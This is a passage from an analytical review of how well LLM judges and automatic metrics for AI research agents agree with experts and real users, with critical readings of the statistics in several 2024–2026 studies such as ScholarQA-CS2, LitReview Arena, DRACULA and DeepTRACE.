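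But the evidence for this difference is weak. On overall preference, agreement was 39 of 60 pairs for near-experts and 43 of 75 for deep experts. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 9 percentage points in favour of the deep experts to 24 in favour of the near-experts. The pairs are not independent, because each question supplies three of them and each expert supplies five questions. The correlations were all lower for deep experts, but percentage agreement was higher for them on three of the four separate measures.

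The two settings differ in more than expertise. The deep experts wrote new questions, a fifth expert joined them, and FutureHouse's Falcon replaced Elicit, which Hwang and colleagues could no longer access. This replacement probably raised agreement with the deep experts, since Elicit had caused so many disagreements. The effects of the new questions and the extra expert are unknown.

The results on the random questions also fit poorly with the theory that the judge resembles a less specialised reader. The experts on those questions had no particular connection to the subject, so the judge should have agreed with them at least as well as with the more specialised experts. It matched them on 51.6% of pairs, with a correlation of 0.25, which is no better than its result with the deep experts. One possible reason is that near-experts and deep experts rated each measure before choosing a favourite,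 which may have led them to use criteria closer to the benchmark's.

A follow-up on relevance gives somewhat better support. Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 passages on which they and the judge had disagreed, with the judge's reasons where available. Both near-experts and deep experts insisted on their own verdict only 15–17% of the time. In the remaining cases, near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's verdict, and deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective (p = 0.004). This shows that people who know less about a subject are easier to persuade, but not quite that they and the judge see the same things. The significance test also treats the passages as independent, although they come from 20 reports and at most five people.

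To settle this, a near-expert and the person who wrote each question would have to rate the same reports. Until someone does this, it's safest to conclude that agreement with near-experts doesn't guarantee agreement with specialists, so a developer who wants to know whether specialists would accept a report needs to ask them.

### Why benchmarks report such different agreement

Hwang and colleagues also list the agreement that other benchmarks have reported. OpenScholar and ResearchQA test answers to scholarly questions, while *DeepResearch Bench*, DeepResearch-ReportEval and DeepResearchGym cover general research reports:

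| Benchmark | Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between experts and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch-ReportEval | 4 | not reported | 61.1% |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | kappa of 0.87 | kappa of 0.72 |

The table doesn't establish that ScholarQA-CS2 has one of the worst judges, although it appears to, because the studies measured agreement differently. DeepResearchGym reports kappas, which are corrected for chance agreement and so can't be compared with percentages. The percentages are also hard to compare with each other because they depend on how each study treated ties and which systems it compared.

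**Ties.** Suppose an expert and a judge compare 100 pairs of reports. They prefer the same report in 50 pairs and different reports in 14. Both call a tie in 10 pairs, and only one of them calls a tie in the remaining 26.

| Rule | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A one-sided tie is a disagreement | (50 + 10) / 100 | 60% |
| A one-sided tie earns half credit | (50 + 10 + 13) / 100 | 73% |
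| Leave out every pair with a tie | 50 / (50 + 14) | 78% |

All three rules are defensible. The first is the strictest and gives the 55.0% and 51.6% figures. The last measures only how often the judge agrees with the expert when both have a clear preference.

The agreement expected by chance also depends on the rule for counting a verdict as correct. Chen and colleagues require it to match the expert's exactly, including ties. Their judges averaged 56.4% across six sets of long texts, which the researchers describe as only slightly above a random baseline of 50%. But when ties are possible, random verdicts would usually match less than half the time, so the judges beat chance by somewhat more than that comparison implies.

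**Systems.** Two reports of similar quality are hard to tell apart, for people as well as for judges. Hwang and colleagues recalculated their own results for different selections from the six systems:

| Systems included | Agreement between experts | Agreement between experts and judge |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA and the small model trained on its answers | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The same two and OpenAI Deep Research | 57.0% | 44.6% |
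| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| ScholarQA, OpenAI Deep Research and Perplexity | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| ScholarQA and Perplexity | 73.1% | 83.7% |

Every row uses the same judge, experts and rule for ties, yet agreement between the judge and the experts ranges from 43% to 84%. With three clearly different systems, it is 71.4%, almost the same as for *DeepResearch Bench*. The exact values are uncertain because each pair of systems was compared only about 40 times on average, and Hwang and colleagues selected the systems for each row after seeing how the experts had ranked them.

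The researchers attribute the changes in agreement to both the number of systems and their closeness, but closeness appears to matter much more. Adding a third system to the two closest ones barely changed agreement, while adding one to the two most distinct systems lowered it, probably because the third system lay between them and created harder comparisons. For two close systems, the judge agreed with experts on 43.4% of pairs, 12 points less than the experts agreed with each other. This low agreement is a problem for developers, who mostly compare a new version of an agent with the previous one.

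A judge that does well on one benchmark's reports may do much worse on another's. Chen and colleagues tested eight model configurations as judges. With a rubric, they averaged 71% accuracy on 200 reports from *DeepResearch Bench* and 48% on 640 newer reports with their original tables and layout. The rubric raised accuracy by 16 points on the older reports and 6 on the newer ones.

### When the comparison includes human writing

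Most of these tests compare AI-written reports only with each other. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also included reviews written by people. They recruited 105 researchers who had written AI papers, matched them to topics they knew and collected about 3,000 blind comparisons. The researchers ranked the human reviews first. In comparisons with a clear winner, AI reviews beat human ones only 23.0% of the time.

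An LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, then evaluated 500 of the comparisons and ranked the human reviews eighth of ten. The paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.467 between the judge's and the experts' rankings on overall usefulness, and describes LLM judges as substantially misaligned with experts.

The correlation calculated directly from the published ratings is 0.64, but it rises to 0.97 without the human-written reviews, which suggests a narrower problem. The judge and the experts ranked the nine AI systems almost identically but disagreed sharply about the human-written reviews. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge mistakes the fluency of AI writing for quality, which fits this pattern. The judge may be good enough for ranking research agents, but it would be a very bad choice for deciding whether they write better reviews than researchers do.

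On single comparisons, the judge matched the experts 60.6% of the time, while experts matched each other 86.1% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the scoring. The judge had to choose a winner and got half a point whenever the expert called a tie or rejected both reviews, so it could not have reached 100%.

Zhao and colleagues improved the judge by showing it similar comparisons with the experts' verdicts, along with research gaps taken from the human reviews. The reported correlation rose to 0.792. However, the examples drawn from human reviews could have taught the judge simply to favour human reviews, rather than what experts value. It would help to know whether the ranking of the AI systems also improved.

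### Validations that make agreement look higher

How a study asks people for their verdicts can affect the result as much as the choice of systems. *A Tale of Two Graphs* reports 97.5% agreement with its judge on 254 rubric criteria. Its five annotators saw the judge's scores and reasons and marked each as "reasonable" or "unreasonable". People can find a score of 7 reasonable when they would have given a 5, and a fluent explanation makes that more likely. The 97.5% therefore measures how often people accept the judge's verdicts, which is bound to be higher than how often they would give the same verdicts on their own.

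Agreement between LLM judges is weak evidence too, as the TREC test showed. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), models labelling research questions agreed with each other with a kappa of about 0.6, three times their agreement with people. People also agreed poorly with each other (a kappa of 0.17), so the labels were hard to apply. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues compared how well reviews support their claims, two LLM judges agreed on 74.7% of comparisons, but experts agreed with each other on only 55.6% and with Qwen's judge on 55.4%.

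### What a validation should report

Evidence that a judge measures one property well does not show that it measures another well. Zhang and colleagues make this their main point about human checks in their October 2026 survey, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, using SurGE, a benchmark for literature surveys, as an example. Experts ranked SurGE's surveys, which supports its scores for structure and content, but nobody checked its separate judgements about citations. By the same reasoning, the 51.6% for ScholarQA-CS2 is little evidence for the accuracy of its citation scores, and the 69% is no evidence for the accuracy of its coverage scores.

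The survey recommends stating the task and the intended claim, the data and its version, the judge and scoring method, the size of the sample and the unit of analysis, and the conditions under which the results apply. For literature reports, it adds the date at which the search ended, how the evaluator built the reference answers, whether other valid answers could earn credit, and what each percentage is a percentage of. These are sensible minimum requirements. The intended claim should come first, because it determines which test a study needs:

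| Intended use of the score | What to compare with experts |
|---|---|
| Ranking different agents | average scores per system, with enough systems for a meaningful correlation |
| Choosing between versions of one agent | verdicts on reports from versions that are about equally close |
| Deciding whether to trust one report | scores for single reports |
| Stating what share of claims has support | labels on the same claims, with errors in each direction |
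| Comparing agents with human authors | a set of reports that includes human writing |

Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 for *DRBench Pro*. This describes how well its scores rank six agents' reports on the same task, so it is stronger evidence for using the scores to compare reports on a task than for using them as absolute measures of quality.

For comparisons between reports, the most useful addition would be a table of raw verdicts, showing how often the expert and the judge each preferred the first report, preferred the second or called a tie. Readers could then apply a different rule for ties or calculate kappa. A separate table for each pair of systems would show when one system, such as Elicit, causes most of the disagreement. Confidence intervals should treat the question as the unit, because three verdicts on the same question are not independent.

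Evaluators should report the human judgements in the same detail. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how much the experts knew about the questions and how often they disagreed, and choosing experts to suit the purpose. Near-experts may be the better standard for a tool aimed at general researchers, but specialists are needed to check whether the details are right. The experts should give their verdicts before they see the judge's. At least two experts should judge each report, because the evaluator needs to know how often experts agree with each other to tell whether 60% agreement with the judge is poor or close to the best possible.

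Studies often end by reporting that the judge's agreement with people did not differ significantly from people's agreement with each other. Zhang and colleagues, discussing a benchmark for machine-learning research, point out that this doesn't show the two are equal. A small study will rarely find a significant difference even when the judge is clearly worse. An evaluator who wants to replace experts with a judge should decide in advance how much worse the judge may be, then collect enough verdicts to rule out a larger gap. With 60 pairs of reports, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the near-expert test could not have ruled out a gap of 10 points.

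## What users noticed that the scores missed

The offline tests of MyScholarQA used synthetic users, so they couldn't show whether real people found the reports useful. In March 2026, Balepur and colleagues also reported on sessions with 21 real users, all computer science researchers who already used research agents. Each brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute interview. They corrected the profile the system had inferred from their papers, chose actions, and rated how well the reports carried out those actions, explaining their reasons aloud.

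The interviews produced 1,044 judgements of profiles, actions and reports, and 73% were favourable. One researcher sorted the unfavourable ones by type of complaint. A second researcher checked 60 of the labels and agreed with 90% of them.

### Complaints about the reports

| Complaint | Share of complaints about reports | Closest automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Too vague or general to be useful | 38.0% | coverage |
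| Wrong style or format | 25.3% | none |
| Part of an action ignored | 22.8% | action adherence |
| Factual error or wrong citation | 10.1% | citation precision and recall |
| Contradiction or repetition between sections | 3.8% | none |

The percentages are shares of complaints, not of reports, and they fit a total of only 79 complaints (30, 20, 18, 8 and 3).

The adherence judge is designed to find ignored actions, so Balepur and colleagues overstate when they write that their offline scores could detect none of the common complaints. But the judge can easily miss a requirement that an action only implies. For example, a user who needs to choose training data for a citation checker might approve the action "add a section on datasets". The resulting section might name four datasets and call them diverse and widely used, without giving their sizes or identifying which have human labels. The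 judge would probably pass this section, because its prompt gives a very similar case as an example of success, even though the user needs the missing details to choose a dataset.

The missing requirement may already be written down, because each action includes an explanation of how it might help the user. An evaluator could also give the judge that explanation and ask whether the section would help someone choose training data.

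Complaints about presentation are harder to anticipate because they differ from person to person. Some participants who often write code wanted code snippets, while some theorists wanted formulas, and a single rubric that every report must satisfy can't reflect both preferences.

The low share of factual complaints is weak evidence that the reports were accurate. Participants had about 15 minutes to rate reports, which is not enough to open many sources, and a citation that doesn't support its claim is usually harder to notice than a vague paragraph. The interviews therefore can't replace citation checks.

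Some users also made the mistake of assuming that a report had left out an action when the system highlighted no text for it, although the system may have failed to highlight the relevant text.

### Could a judge have predicted the complaints?

Balepur and colleagues next tested whether LLM judges could have found these problems without the interviews. They used the nine kinds of complaint that had at least 50 test examples each, and three of these kinds concerned reports. For every output that a user disliked, they added two that the same user liked, one chosen at random and one as similar in style to the disliked output as possible. A judge that always answered "satisfied" would therefore be right two-thirds of the time.

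Four judges received six examples, a description of the possible problem and the material that the user had seen. None did significantly better than always answering "satisfied". Giving them fewer examples or leaving out the description didn't help.

This is good evidence against replacing interviews with an untrained judge, but it doesn't show that satisfaction is unpredictable. The test for ignored actions had only about 54 examples, so a judge would have needed about 80% accuracy or more to beat 67% convincingly.

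Accuracy also understates a judge's performance here. Suppose a judge flags 12 of the 18 disliked outputs and wrongly flags 12 of the 36 liked ones. It is right on 36 of 54, the same as a judge that never flags anything, even though it found two-thirds of the disliked outputs and its kappa is 0.31 instead of 0. Recall for the disliked outputs would have been more informative.

Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one system and that other prompts, or judges trained on more data, might do better. The judges also had no data on what each user had liked before.

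### Carrying out the wrong actions

In *DRACULA* (April 2026), Balepur and colleagues collected that history. Nineteen computer science researchers used MyScholarQA for about 450 hours over five weeks. They picked questions that ScholarQA users had asked, and the system proposed eight actions for each, four based on the question alone and four that also drew on the researcher's papers. The researchers made 8,103 decisions about whether to accept an action, then judged how well the reports carried out the 5,230 they accepted.

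Users accepted about 65% of the actions and considered a higher percentage of the accepted ones well executed. Balepur and colleagues conclude that choosing useful actions is harder for the system than carrying them out.

The offline adherence scores don't account for this, because the synthetic users rejected nothing. If real users would reject 35% of such actions, a report that carried out all eight actions would score 100% but include nearly three things its reader didn't want.

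Users most often rejected an action because it narrowed the subject too much (397 cases). They also rejected actions that were irrelevant, missed their goal or added more than they needed. They rejected an action because they thought the system couldn't do it in only 19 cases. Users accepted 80% of actions that summarised key points, but only 49% of those that drew connections to other fields.

The appendix also tests whether LLM judges can reproduce the users' verdicts on execution. The first three columns give the results without examples in the prompt:

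| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa | Implied share of actions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 0.715 | 0.44 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.7% | 0.696 | 0.41 | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 0.685 | 0.39 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.9% | 0.680 | 0.39 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 0.614 | 0.29 | 82% |

GPT-5's 73% is well below the 86% agreement between a researcher and MyScholarQA's adherence judge. The two figures come from different models, prompts and reports, and the people involved also answered different questions. The researcher checked whether the report followed the action, while the users judged whether it did so to their satisfaction.

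The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, kappa and Matthews correlation. Together, these determine how often each judge and the users gave each verdict, but not which verdict was "pass" and which was "fail". On the more plausible reading, users passed about 55% of the actions and every judge passed a larger share than the users did.

That 55% fits poorly with the main finding. Users accepted 68% of the actions in the test data for choices, which covers the most recent questions. If the execution test used the same questions, users were less satisfied with the execution than with the choice of actions. Balepur and colleagues may have changed the mix of verdicts for this test, but they don't mention doing so. The claim that execution is the easier part depends on this comparison, but the finding that many proposed actions are unwanted does not.

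### Choices that change

If a model could predict which actions a user will accept, the system could propose better ones. Balepur and colleagues tested this with several kinds of information about the user. These are GPT-5's results:

| Information given to GPT-5 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.497 |
| 1,000 past choices from all users | 0.614 |
| Five rules written by the user | 0.603 |
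| Five rules that GPT-5 inferred from the user's choices | 0.631 |
| The user's own past choices | 0.683 |
| The user's own past choices and papers | 0.582 |

The user's past choices predicted later choices better than any other information, including the user's own description of an ideal system. Adding the papers made the predictions worse, which is a problem for a system that builds its profiles from papers.

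Even a score of 0.683 leaves many errors, partly because users change their minds. Five months later, 18 of the researchers made their choices again for four of their earlier questions. Their new choices matched their old ones with a macro-F1 of only 0.672. GPT-5 scored 0.664 on the same choices.

Some of these changes had clear reasons. One user first accepted an action that reinterpreted hallucinations as a problem with how models generate text, but later wanted solutions rather than new insights. Another first accepted a definition of fall detection because it suited the intended audience, then rejected it as unnecessary for their own reading. Each user's question stayed the same, so no judge could have inferred the change from it.

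Individual users' consistency ranged from 0.434 to 0.945, and GPT-5 predicted some of the most consistent users poorly, so the similar scores don't mean it has reached the limit of what is predictable. Each person's score rests on only about 32 choices, though, so part of that range is chance.

An approved list of actions therefore describes what the user wanted on one occasion. Evaluators can reasonably reuse old lists to measure whether a new system follows them, but the lists are less suited to measuring user satisfaction. A system meant to satisfy the user should ask again what they want.

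### Accepted plans are not always good plans

Balepur and colleagues then used their results to generate new actions. Eighteen researchers asked ten more questions each. They accepted 85.7% of the actions based on their past choices, 81.7% of those based on the question alone, 74.1% of those based on their written preferences and 68.2% of those based on their papers. Using past choices was only slightly better than using the question alone, but only about 12% of the actions from the two methods overlapped, so past choices gave users additional options they often wanted.

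This test measured which actions people accepted, not whether the resulting reports helped them, and the two can differ a lot. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer maths and trivia questions with the help of plans written by language models. Participants first said which of two plans would help them more, then received one of the two at random. This let the researchers compare the plans people preferred with the plans that led to faster and more accurate answers.

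Across 4,388 attempts and 5,584 comparisons, people's preferences predicted the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were about equally successful with plans they had preferred and plans they hadn't. They tended to prefer short plans and plans that repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted helpfulness.

The gap may be larger or smaller for literature reports, because they have no single right answer and their readers don't carry out the plan. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a user's approval as proof of a good plan. To test the plan itself, an evaluator could give some users, chosen at random, reports based on actions they rejected, then measure how well users complete a task with their reports.

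Jia and colleagues built a plan-quality judge that checks whether a plan divides the goal into as few workable steps as possible and uses the most suitable tool for each. For a question about how well citation checks agree with human judgments, the plan "search for studies and summarise them" would be easy to follow but might produce a report with no agreement figures.

Plan quality was also the hardest property to judge consistently. On repeated runs over the same traces, its judge had the lowest Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, at 0.628. Automatic changes to the judge's prompt raised alpha to 0.814, but they were optimized only for consistency, so the judge may not have become more accurate.

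A separate set of prompt changes helped the judge catch 76.2% of known plan-quality errors, up from 52.4%. These percentages would fit 16 and 11 out of 21 errors, so the improvement is promising but uncertain. The errors came from traces of an agent answering short questions. The judge had no information about what a particular user wanted, so a plan could pass this check and still contain actions the user would reject.

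### Turning complaints into automatic checks

Researchers can measure some of the faults that matter to users without relying on users to find them. The best evidence comes from *Search Engines in an AI Era*, in which Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) started with users' complaints and wrote a formula for each one they could measure. They interviewed 21 people who had or were working towards a doctorate. Each spent 90 minutes comparing Google with one of three AI search engines, using questions from their own field and questions on disputed public issues.

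The researchers identified 16 kinds of problem. All 21 participants complained that answers lacked detail and that some citations didn't support the text. Nineteen noticed one-sided answers to disputed questions, and 16 noticed overconfident language.

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, extended the resulting checks to research agents. A language model splits each answer into statements and compares every statement with every listed source. This gives two grids, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other showing which sources support it. Two of the eight scores are then

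unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports / relevant statements

citation thoroughness = citations to a supporting source / all statement–source pairs with support

Thoroughness falls when a source supports a statement but the answer doesn't cite it there. A third score, citation accuracy, is citation precision with each source tested alone. The checks for tone and balance use only the 168 disputed questions. An answer is one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against the position in the question. It is overconfident if it is one-sided and a judge gives its tone the highest of five confidence ratings.

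These are some of the results from August 2025:

| Agent | One-sided | Overconfident | Listed sources never cited | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 19.6% | 66.3% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 57.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 0.0% | 32.6% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

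The method can measure faults that an ordinary citation check misses. YouChat, for example, listed an average of 57 sources per answer but cited only a third of them. Copilot's answers were nearly always one-sided but never overconfident, so one-sidedness and overconfidence need separate scores. But an answer counts as balanced if it contains even one opposing sentence, so a system can easily improve its one-sidedness score without making its answers much fairer.

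The exact figures should be treated with caution. Perplexity's answers had about six citations each, of which 58% were accurate, so three or four statements per answer should have had support. But the table implies only about 0.2 supported relevant statements per answer. Both figures could be right if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements, but the judge's instructions describe cited sentences as almost always relevant. Four of GPT-5's eight scores are also exactly 87.5% or 12.5%, which is odd for averages over many answers. In a check of 100 examples, the judge's verdicts on support correlated only moderately with human labels (0.62).

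*DeepTRACE* is therefore better evidence that users' complaints can be turned into checks than it is of the agents' exact error rates. It also doesn't test whether an answer is right. Nine of the 16 design recommendations from the interviews have a corresponding score, and some of the matches are loose. For example, the recommendation to favour expert sources is paired with citation thoroughness, which counts an expert's paper and an anonymous blog equally if both support the statement.

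No score measures missing detail, although every participant complained about it and it was also the most common complaint about MyScholarQA's reports. Making reports longer is unlikely to be enough to fix this. Answers in the earlier study were often very short, which may have caused the complaint there, but MyScholarQA's users had long, multi-section reports and still wanted more detail.

Some of this detail should be measurable. One participant in the Venkit and colleagues interviews wanted numbers behind the claims, and a program could count the sections that contain them. But a report could pass that check with irrelevant numbers. The judges in the MyScholarQA test were asked directly whether the content was specific enough for the user, and they did no better than always answering "satisfied". A new score for detail would need to pass the same test with more examples before it could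 replace users' opinions.
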